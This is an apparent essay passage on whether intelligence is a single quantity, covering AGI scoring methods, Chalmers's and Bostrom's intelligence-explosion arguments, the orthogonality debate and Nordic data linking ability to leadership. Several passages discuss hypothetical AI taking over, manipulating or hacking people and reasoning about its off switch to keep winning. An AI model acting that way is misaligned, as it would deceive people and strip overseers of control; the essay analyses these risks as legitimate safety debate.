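The robot result could be evidence for Epoch's deep world. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model improved even at robotics tasks it was never explicitly trained on, and that it outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots. If so, skill gained elsewhere carried over to a very different kind of task. But "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on related material, and outsiders can't inspect the data.

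Mowshowitz also thinks that for most everyday purposes Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model. Once a model is good enough for a task, extra capability improves the result little. He reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the full range of human abilities, and "jagged" means that some of its abilities are very strong and others surprisingly weak.

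### Averaging ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure progress towards AGI in October 2025. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they borrowed the hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built on the work of Cattell, Horn and Carroll, and scored AI models from 0 to 100% in ten areas:

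- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

The AGI score is the plain average of the ten. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 58%.

With a plain average, a strength can make up for any weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence, because a missing ability can act as a *bottleneck*, limiting what a system can do however good its other abilities are. "Coherence" in his title means balance between abilities and has nothing to do with consistent preferences. He replaces the plain average with the generalised mean:

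M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores in the n areas, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and when p is far below zero the result is close to the lowest score. The formula is undefined at p = 0, where the geometric mean replaces it by multiplying the scores and taking the nth root.

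For example, one system scores 90 and 10 in two areas and another scores 50 in both. Both have an ordinary average of 50. The uneven system gets 30 at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean), while the even one stays at 50.

Fourati applied this to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. His preferred measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
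| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Average from p = −1 to p = 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scores so low on the stricter measures mainly because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million. A floor a thousand times higher, which is still only a tenth of a per cent, would have roughly doubled GPT-5's geometric mean, from 16% to over 30%. He also imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except for a memory score of 30%. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%.

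Such a jump makes sense if memory was holding back everything else. An employee who forgets every conversation overnight is not much use, however brilliant. But a model can write notes and read them the next day, which may make up for much of the weakness. The right value of p depends on how easily a system can work around what it lacks, and that will differ between tasks. Translating a letter, for example, doesn't require remembering yesterday's letter.

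Fourati finds support for GPT-5's 24% in other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles, versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18%, which are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the designers could have raised or lowered the scores by making the puzzles easier or harder.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect the jaggedness to last. They call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and unfamiliar ones "strange intelligence". AI systems are built differently from us and have a different history, so they are likely to be superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and occasionally wrong in ways that few people would be.

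They roughly accept Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but think any single score depends on arbitrary choices, such as how to weight different tasks, even if the score penalises severe weaknesses. Fourati's floor and his range of p are two such choices.

Their argument also affects how to interpret test results. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake an obvious object for something else. Critics often conclude that the classifier never understood the object. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats this as proof that people lack general intelligence. If intelligence has many dimensions, an absurd mistake or a high IQ score is evidence about only one of a system's abilities.

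This seems right for comparisons between machines and people. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories but averaged 58%, a profile that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. It is less convincing for comparisons between language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but a median rank correlation of 0.73 is not weak. A model that is far ahead of another in maths is probably, but not certainly, ahead in coding too.

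They also think a system with superhuman strengths and real deficits is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines and people have different architectures. But this argument gives no reason to think that any particular weakness will last. For example, they list manual dexterity as something AI systems struggle with, and one new version of Claude more than doubled its predecessor's score at controlling a simulated robot. Although controlling a simulated robot is easier than working in a real kitchen, a safety plan that relied on machines staying clumsy would look fragile.

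### Realists and pluralists

People can disagree about the same scores because they start from different ideas of what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two poles, with many researchers somewhere between them. Realists think that intelligence is a single capacity, that science can discover how it works, and that we can rank different systems by how well they approximate it. Pluralists think that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, and that ranking such different systems makes no sense.

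Desert ants illustrate the dispute. An ant finds its way home across bare ground by tracking the distances and directions it has walked. In a forest, this would work much worse than using landmarks. A realist will say that ants and people both solve the problem of finding a good route, using different methods. A pluralist will answer that this shared problem exists only in the mind of the scientist who describes them both.

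The two camps also interpret progress in AI differently. When larger models improve on many tasks, realists see them approaching general intelligence and treat the remaining failures as engineering problems. Pluralists think the models have learned the patterns in more kinds of text, and that their failures reveal a basic mismatch with human thought. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who used the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison to a monkey that climbs a tree but makes no progress towards the moon. Benchmark scores are still rising, and the record on Epoch's index has gone up by about 50 points since GPT-4, but benchmarks can reveal an obstacle only where somebody has made a test for it.

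The strongest pluralist claim, that comparisons between systems are meaningless, doesn't fit the data on language models. Their ranks on one benchmark predict their ranks on others, and some models beat others on every test both have taken. Pluralism also has a difficulty that Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

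The data don't show that realists are right either. Epoch's contingent world, where developers pay for each ability separately, would produce a general factor without any single capacity behind it. The samples also consist almost entirely of language models with similar designs and training data, so they can't show whether ants, people and machines share one capacity. Adding specialised chess and go programs would probably lower some of the correlations.

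Dhar and colleagues suggest that AI researchers stop arguing about intelligence and measure generality, which they define as average performance over a range of tasks. In their example, an engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can train and test it on all three without believing in a hidden "athletic intelligence". This works for those three sports, but to predict whether the robot will be good at a fourth, such as tennis, we need to know why it is good at the first three. If one shared skill explains its success, it may well be good at tennis too, but if it learned each sport separately, we have much less reason to expect that. Dhar and colleagues prove that learning from several tasks gives better guarantees about new ones, but only when the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old, and someone still has to choose that distribution.

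Oldenburg and colleagues also describe realists as worrying mainly about a superintelligence with general abilities, and pluralists as worrying about separate harms in areas such as criminal justice and employment. But a pluralist could still expect machines to overtake people in nearly every field, one field at a time, starting with those where somebody is willing to pay for it. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit in principle to how many abilities developers could train separately, as long as they have the data, computing power and money.

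## Does the case for superintelligence need a single scale?

If each ability takes separate work, machines could still overtake people in one field after another. But Bostrom expects faster progress, with a machine improving its own intelligence and each gain making the next one easier. Davis objects that this expectation depends on treating intelligence as one quantity.

### Davis and the equations

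Bostrom's book has a simple equation for how fast a machine's intelligence, I, grows:

dI/dt = D / R

D is the design effort that goes into improving the machine, and R is how hard the machine is to improve. Once the machine does most of the design work itself, D rises with the machine's intelligence, I. If D is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

Davis expected Bostrom to call the single scale of intelligence a simplification, but thinks the argument relies on it. Without it, he sees much less reason to expect a quick jump from human to superhuman intelligence. Processing speed and memory size are real quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and they don't seem to explain much of the difference between people. Davis also doubts that more intelligence must bring much more power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to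 a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if the right comparison is an elephant and a mouse.

Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's reply, quotes Bostrom to argue against this reading. Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and says we would have "no idea of what such an AI could actually do". It might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve IQ test questions brilliantly and do little else. Bostrom also says one could represent a system's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space, and that his equations are only illustrations.

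These quotations show that Bostrom doesn't believe in a single scale, but Davis's charge was that Bostrom's conclusion needs one. To test that, suppose a machine has two abilities, programming and chip design, both at level 10, and each rises every year by a quarter of their sum. Both reach 15 after one year, 22.5 after two and about 577 after ten, the same exponential growth as a single quantity that rises by half each year. Now suppose chip design is stuck at 10 because new factories take years to build, and programming rises each year by half of whichever ability is lower. After ten years programming has reached 60. So a rapid takeoff doesn't need a single scale, but Davis is right that the case is weaker without one, because someone then has to show that no essential ability will hold back the rest.

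Bensinger accepts most of that burden. He replaces "how intelligent will it get?" with five questions:

1. Is the first superintelligence likely to come from systems that improve themselves?
2. How much of that improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that makes it easier to improve the same ability again?
3. Will the improvements speed up, or will they repeatedly stall?
4. Will the other abilities we care about improve too, or lag far behind?
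5. Does the whole process take decades, months or hours?

None of them mentions a total score. Bensinger also expects general AI to be uneven, since electrical engineering helps with more goals than impressionist painting does. In 2015 he wrote that he saw no obvious reason for such systems to have a number as informative as the human g factor. He may have conceded too much, because it has since turned out that language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others.

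He still defends the word "intelligence" as a rough term. In his example, soon after the invention of writing, a Sumerian merchant notices that good ideas lead to more good ideas and predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. Nobody could measure that quantity, and in hindsight it covers several different breakthroughs. The merchant would still have predicted the future better than neighbours who expected nothing to change.

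Speed is a simpler case, because we can compare two copies of the same mind on one scale if they differ only in speed. Davis says running faster only saves time. Bensinger answers that saving time is the whole worry, since scientists who think a million times faster than people would get through about 115 years of thought in an hour. He admits they might spend much of that time waiting, for example if the next discovery requires a particle accelerator that nobody has built.

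### Kelly and "smarter than humans"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more sweeping objection in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He challenges readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, by intelligence. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things.

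Kelly expects machines to be just as mixed. Calculators are already better than us at arithmetic, and search engines at memory, and he expects future machines to think in ways that no animal does. He would call them "extra-human" instead of superhuman. He also thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He thinks no single machine will outdo us at everything we do, just as no single machine today beats an average person at every physical task.

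The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Felten supposes that intelligence does have many dimensions, but says the conclusion doesn't follow. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, accurate hitting, powerful hitting and judging which pitches to leave alone. Every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better centre fielder than he is, however much running matters compared with throwing.

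This is Pareto dominance, which we met in the comparison of Claude with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose we score people and two machines on three abilities:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine A | 6 | 50 | 7 |
| Machine B | 4 | 50 | 50 |

Machine A is ahead of humans under any weighting. Even if only ability 1 counts, A leads by 6 to 5. The units don't matter either, because stretching or squeezing any of the three scales leaves A ahead on all of them.

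Machine B doesn't dominate humans. It scores higher than they do under any weighting that gives ability 1 less than about 97.8%, but that threshold depends on the units. At 98%, B scores 4.92 and humans score 5. And if success at a task depends only on the weakest ability, B scores 4 and humans score 5, however good B is at the other two.

So "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for a machine like A. But the more abilities we count, the harder it is for a machine to dominate. If it has a 90% chance of beating people at each of 20 unrelated abilities, it has only a 12% chance of beating them at all 20. Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on Felten's post, is that we can list and measure the skills a centre fielder needs, but there is no agreed list of the skills that make up intelligence.

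Kelly could therefore be right that no machine will ever beat us at everything, but that wouldn't make us safe. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns and we can't, yet this has never given them much protection from us. Similarly, machine B could be more dangerous than machine A if ability 1 is something like writing poetry and the other two are hacking and weapons design.

His point about trade-offs is strongest when resources are fixed. A designer with a given budget may have to give up memory to get speed, but next year's computer can have more of both. A general machine also doesn't need to beat the best specialised machine at every task to beat people. It could use a calculator for arithmetic, as we do.

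Felten says instead that if intelligence really has many dimensions, machines will overtake us gradually, in more and more respects, rather than at one moment. He thinks this has been going on for years.

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence now accept the basic criticism that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares say so on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page called *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*. They agree that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that nothing about these obstacles makes them likely to stop AI near the human level, and that humans have a huge advantage over chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't one quantity either. This is a good reply to anyone who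 thinks complexity alone rules out superintelligence, but it doesn't show which abilities will pass the human level, or whether they will do so at around the same time.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers had worked out a version of the argument without a scale before Bostrom's book appeared. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) starts from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Its crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He then restates the argument in terms of two abilities instead of intelligence.

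The first, G, is an ability that helps a system to create other systems with more of the same ability. Chalmers's example is programming. The other, H, is anything we care about, such as doing science or making weapons. The argument runs as follows:

1. We can create a system with more G than we have.
2. In the systems that descend from it, any proportional increase in G brings at least the same proportional increase in the highest G that the system can create.
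3. For any level of H, however high, there is a level of G above which every one of these systems has at least that much H.
4. So unless something prevents the systems from using their abilities, both G and H will rise far above human levels.

To illustrate steps 1 and 2, suppose our programming ability is 100 and the best system we can build has 110. That system is 1.1 times as good as we are, so by step 2 the best system it can build is at least 1.1 times as good as the best we can build, or at least 121. The next has at least 133, and after n generations the ability is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. It therefore takes at most 49 generations to reach a hundred times our ability.

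Step 3 connects programming to everything else. It is a much weaker condition than step 2 and allows H to rise extremely slowly. Suppose H is skill at negotiation, and that it starts at 10 and gains one point each time programming ability doubles. H will eventually pass any level, so step 3 is true. But to reach 100 it needs 90 doublings, which take about 655 generations if each improves programming ability by 10%. The argument is valid, but we can't infer from it how long we would wait for a superhuman negotiator after the first superhuman programmer.

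Chalmers's argument still needs a scale, because step 2 compares ratios and so G needs meaningful numbers. He notes that the original argument about intelligence can succeed on one measure and fail on its logarithm, and the same applies here. If we score programmers by the logarithm of their ability, each generation gains the same number of points, so the ratios between generations shrink and step 2 fails. But it is easier to choose a sensible scale for one ability than for intelligence as a whole. We could time how long a programmer takes to write a working program, and most people would agree on what "twice as fast" means.

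He also weakens the assumptions in two ways. The links between abilities need to hold only within some type of machine that can keep producing more of its own type, not in every possible machine. It is also enough for G to bring the ability to create systems with H, rather than H itself. For example, a good programmer who negotiates badly may still be able to build a system that negotiates well.

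Chalmers sees three kinds of obstacle. There may be no ability that keeps amplifying itself, for instance because the gains shrink with each generation. There may be such an ability, but increasing it may not improve any other ability that matters. Or the abilities may exist but go unused, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a decision not to build such systems or active efforts to stop them. He thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle, and that the case for an intelligence explosion is otherwise fairly good. Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on assumptions about growth that lack enough support.

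### Six superpowers

Bostrom's book also contains a list that does much of the same work without a scale. He describes six "cognitive superpowers", which *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out:

- **Intelligence amplification:** making itself or other systems more capable.
- **Strategising:** planning towards distant goals and against opponents.
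- **Social manipulation:** persuading and exploiting people.
- **Hacking:** breaking into computer systems.
- **Technology research:** inventing things, including weapons.
- **Economic productivity:** earning money, which can buy most other things.

In Chalmers's terms, intelligence amplification is G and the other five superpowers are candidates for H. The list covers much less than the "virtually all domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A machine could have all six superpowers and still be bad at painting, writing novels and cooking. It might not count as a superintelligence, but it would still be hard to compete with.

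Bensinger describes the superpowers as the kinds of intelligence that matter most economically and strategically. He also suggests using "intelligence" for any power that doesn't depend on an agent's physical strength or particular surroundings. That makes the link between intelligence and power partly true by definition, as he partly acknowledges. The list of superpowers is more informative than the word "intelligence" because we can test each item separately, and a system might be superhuman at hacking but mediocre at strategy.

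### A rough concept may be enough

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks critics are wrong to expect the word "intelligence" to name a single essence. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he compares it to physical strength. When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, we mean that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and gripping things. We use one word for these abilities because they usually go together. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, if one punches harder and the other lifts more. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it is pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

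Alexander offers two correlations to show that the concepts are about equally good. Maths and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72. People's grip strength in their better hand correlates with grip strength in their other hand at 0.76.

With a correlation of 0.72 between maths and verbal scores, exceptions become much rarer as the gap between two people grows. If both scores follow bell curves and we pick two people at random, the one who is better at maths will also have the better verbal score about three times out of four. If their maths scores differ by three standard deviations, that rises to about 99%. This is why we can call Tyson stronger than the grandmother but can't say whether he is stronger than Schwarzenegger. People who talk about superintelligence usually have a very large gap in mind, so a loose concept of intelligence might be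 enough for them.

The calculation depends, however, on the machine belonging to a population in which the abilities are correlated. A pocket calculator is further ahead of us in arithmetic than Einstein was ahead of a toddler, but it can't read. Alexander suggests that, as a general principle, people, animals and machines that do better on the maths part of the SAT also do better on the verbal part, but calculators are a clear exception. His principle is more plausible for large neural networks that learn from a great deal of data. He says engineers got further by making such networks bigger than by programming in what linguists and neuroscientists knew, and that GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at nearly everything because it is bigger. Such networks are one of Chalmers's restricted types, within which the abilities might rise together even if they don't in machines generally.

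Alexander also describes a "strength explosion", in which someone puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can take them and become stronger. There is nothing mysterious about this. He thinks the invention of writing did something similar for human intelligence by letting people pass on what they had learned. AI that designs better computer chips would be another case.

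The box works as an example because a strong grip opens the lid and the steroids inside then strengthen every muscle. Grip corresponds to G, and other muscles, such as those in the legs, also benefit. If the box contained hand exercises, only the grip would improve. One box gives only one improvement, so an explosion would need a long series of boxes, each making it possible to open the next. Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and the example supports that.

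### The charge of equivocation

Another objection is that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in different senses at different steps. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three senses in Bostrom's book. Intelligence is sometimes the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans do, sometimes a single measurable quantity, and sometimes skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The post then judges how likely four parts of Bostrom's argument are in each sense:

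| | All human abilities | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid takeoff | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals, such as making paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column in the table has "likely" in every row. On this view, Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity when he argues for a rapid takeoff, but uses the broad sense of the word for superpowers and the narrow sense for the paperclip example.

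The first column's entry for a rapid takeoff seems too pessimistic. According to the post, if intelligence is many abilities, there is no single variable that can drive its own growth. But a commenter replied that an AI could improve several variables at once, and the programming and chip design example shows that this can produce the same growth. Chalmers's argument requires only one ability that amplifies itself and others that improve with it.

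The rows about goals raise a harder problem. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the standard argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both, but only in different senses of "intelligence". They argue that a machine must have *general* intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence is compatible with any goal, holds only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from them.

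Their reason is that a general intelligence could think about its goals. A chess program deals only with the board, so it is no threat. To become one, it would have to consider a wider situation than the game, for example by realising that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this changing the "frame", and compare it to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide that the battle isn't worth winning. They ask why a machine that can keep widening the frame would stop just before asking whether it should care about chess at all.

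Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but says it needs some standard for judging them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by working out which choice leads to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal. The same standard explains where a chess machine's reflection stops, because thinking about the off switch helps it win and giving up chess normally doesn't.

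He allows for exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine changes its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine agrees to care about ecosystems, because that produces more paperclips.

Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that a machine that cares only about winning at the board game go seems unable to have, such as that killing all humans would be bad in itself. Häggström replies that the machine can consider this thought but rejects it because, by its own standard, "bad" means "winning fewer games". More intelligence also makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, and nobody calls that a limitation. Häggström's reply works only if there is no objective standard of good and bad that would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind, and he admits that he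 can't rule one out.

Davis approaches the same problem through the superpowers. He argues that a master manipulator has to understand what people consider moral, and that if it does, it is hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be difficult. MIRI replies that understanding someone's motives doesn't mean sharing them. For example, a confidence trickster may understand honesty better than his victims do and still deceive them.

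Häggström seems to have the stronger argument about a machine that judges everything by one fixed goal, but it is less clear that we will build one. The studies of AI models' preferences and errors found only partial consistency, and a system with several loosely connected aims could revise one in light of another, as people do. But such changes may not be improvements. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence* notes that some famous intellectuals made terrible moral mistakes. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, so we can't rely on its capacity for ethical reflection to keep us safe.

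Häggström also says he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental. He doesn't need a single scale, because he treats intelligence as having many dimensions and defines "more intelligent" as Pareto dominance. But counting all intelligence as instrumental makes the term very broad, since it then includes persuasion, scientific judgement and whatever else helps a machine reach its goals. Like Muehlhauser and Helm's "superoptimizer", his account leaves open whether excellent prediction and planning would bring the other abilities.

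### What would count as evidence

In his version, Chalmers avoids equivocating between abilities by giving each one its own letter and specifying in step 3 exactly what has to connect programming to persuasion. But the argument has no premise about goals. To conclude that there is a danger, we have to add that the same systems that become good at programming and persuasion could keep harmful goals, and defend this for the kind of system that companies are building.

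Evidence for step 2 would come from AI systems that do AI research. We would need to hold the people and computing power fixed and see whether a system that is 10% better at the research produces a successor that is at least 10% better again. Otherwise, people and larger computers may be responsible for the improvement between generations.

Step 3 depends on correlations between particular abilities, but the existing evidence covers only some of the abilities on the list. The benchmark studies show that coding, maths and science scores tend to rise together in language models, which supports a link between programming and technology research. They include much less on strategising and social manipulation, where answers are hard to check. Alexander's argument has the same gap, because a correlation between two halves of an exam doesn't show that exam results correlate with the ability to win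 allies.

An argument from Pareto dominance doesn't depend on abilities being correlated, but it requires comparing the machine with people on every ability that matters. For the six superpowers, that means six comparisons, some of which should be with groups rather than individuals. A machine that can out-hack any individual may still lose to a company's security team, and one that is better than any single strategist may have to compete with a government.

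## Does success take more than intelligence, and could a machine have the rest?

Critics of the optimiser model often appeal to everyday experience. Most of us know someone brilliant who never finishes anything and someone of ordinary ability who runs a thriving business. Psychologists and economists can check how typical such people are by comparing test scores with careers.

### Who does a job well

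Personnel psychologists judge a hiring method by its *validity*, the correlation between people's scores on it and their performance in the job. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of this research that put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, went back over the evidence and concluded that the usual methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new figures side by side:

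| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a validity of 0.51 means that the applicant with the higher score is the better worker in about 67 pairs out of 100. A validity of 0.31 lowers that to about 60 pairs, and guessing would get 50. A newer estimate for cognitive ability tests is lower still, at 0.23, which corresponds to about 57 pairs.

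The main correction concerned range restriction. Suppose test scores correlate with performance at 0.5 among all applicants. If a company hires only the top-scoring half, and researchers study only the people it hired, they will find a correlation of about 0.33, because the low scorers who would have done badly are missing. If it hires only the top tenth, they will find about 0.23. Psychologists therefore adjust their results upwards. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the company had almost never hired on the basis of that test, so their scores usually varied nearly as much as applicants' scores do. The large adjustment came from studies of applicants, and applying it to the studies of employees too made the tests look more predictive than they are.

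Other personnel psychologists think it is too early to downgrade intelligence. One of their complaints is that the new estimates don't account for how complex each job is, and intelligence probably matters more to a surgeon than to a car park attendant. The validity of cognitive ability tests does vary a lot around the average. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is below 0.13 in about a tenth of settings.

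The structured interview predicts performance best of any single method, but it doesn't isolate qualities other than intelligence. The employer asks every applicant the same prepared questions about the job, and a good answer might come from cleverness, experience or tact. Combining methods gives the critics better evidence. Sackett and colleagues took five methods (cognitive ability, conscientiousness, structured interviews, integrity tests and questions about the applicant's past) and calculated the validity of every combination. The average was 0.47, higher than for any single method. Even so, a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the differences in performance.

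### Chief executives and politicians

Doing a job well is very different from having power, so leaders are a better test. Sweden has unusually good data on them, because for decades the military tested almost every man at about 18. A written test measured reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed the conscripts and scored them for qualities such as initiative, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, which are quite close to the virtues the critics list.

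Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched these records to the later careers of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company, with assets of at least $1.3 billion, had scored higher than 83% of men on the written test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and higher than 92% in the interview. He was also taller than 74% of men. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

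Adams and colleagues then estimated how much each trait contributes to a man's chances of running a company. The interview score got 58% of the weight, the written test 31% and height 12%. On these figures, an extra centimetre of height is worth about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 95% of men on the weighted combination of all three traits, but more than 60,000 men scored higher still. About 18,000 of those men had gone into management, over a hundred times the number of large-company chief executives, so a lack of interest in business can't fully explain why so few of them ran large companies. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of that premium.

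Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. "Necessary" seems too strong for intelligence alone, because about 31% of the large-company executives had scored in the lower six of the test's nine bands, compared with 75% of all men.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses the same military records to study Swedish politicians. Mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the written test and 0.70 above on the interview, which the study calls the leadership score. Members of parliament had scored 0.84 above average on the written test, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. Politicians also scored higher than their own brothers. That gap was 70% as large as the gap with the general population on the written test and 78% as large for leadership, so family background explains only part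 of their advantage.

Dal Bó and colleagues also compared professions. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores, followed by academic economists and political scientists, but the academics were among the lowest for leadership. Mayors had the same scores on both measures as the heads of companies with 25 to 250 employees. The cleverest groups are not the ones in charge, which seems to support the critics. Some of this must be a matter of preference, though, since a doctor who could have become a mayor may not have wanted to.

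The interview is also an imperfect measure of character, because the psychologist saw the conscript's cognitive score beforehand, and only men with at least a middling score had the leadership interview. The cognitive and interview scores correlate at only 0.34, but some of the success attributed to character in these studies may be due to intelligence.

### Does intelligence stop mattering at the top?

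A third Swedish study, which got more attention than either of these, is *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023). It found that, among 59,000 men, average cognitive ability rises with wages until about €60,000 a year, then stays flat at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this, because they think that family background and the way early success leads to more success outweigh ability among high earners. A statement from the University of Amsterdam (2023) also attributes a large share of their success to luck.

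The result may be specific to Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) ran the same kind of analysis on Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. The average man in the top 1% of earners was at the 80th percentile for cognitive ability, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and the slope got steeper towards the top. Scores on a personality questionnaire followed almost the same curve. Statistics Finland replaces the very highest wages with a lower figure, but that should flatten the curve, so it can't explain why the Finnish curve is steeper than the Swedish one, a difference Terviö calls a mystery.

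He and two colleagues, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, later repeated the exercise with over 350,000 men each from Finland and Norway. Both countries show the steep slope, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Some high-scoring men earned very little, but almost none of the top earners had very low scores.

Wages may also be the wrong measure of success. Using Swedish data, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström report that cognitive ability predicts income from capital much better than income from work (*The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, 2023). A founder who owns half the company but pays himself a modest salary could look like an average earner in a study of wages.

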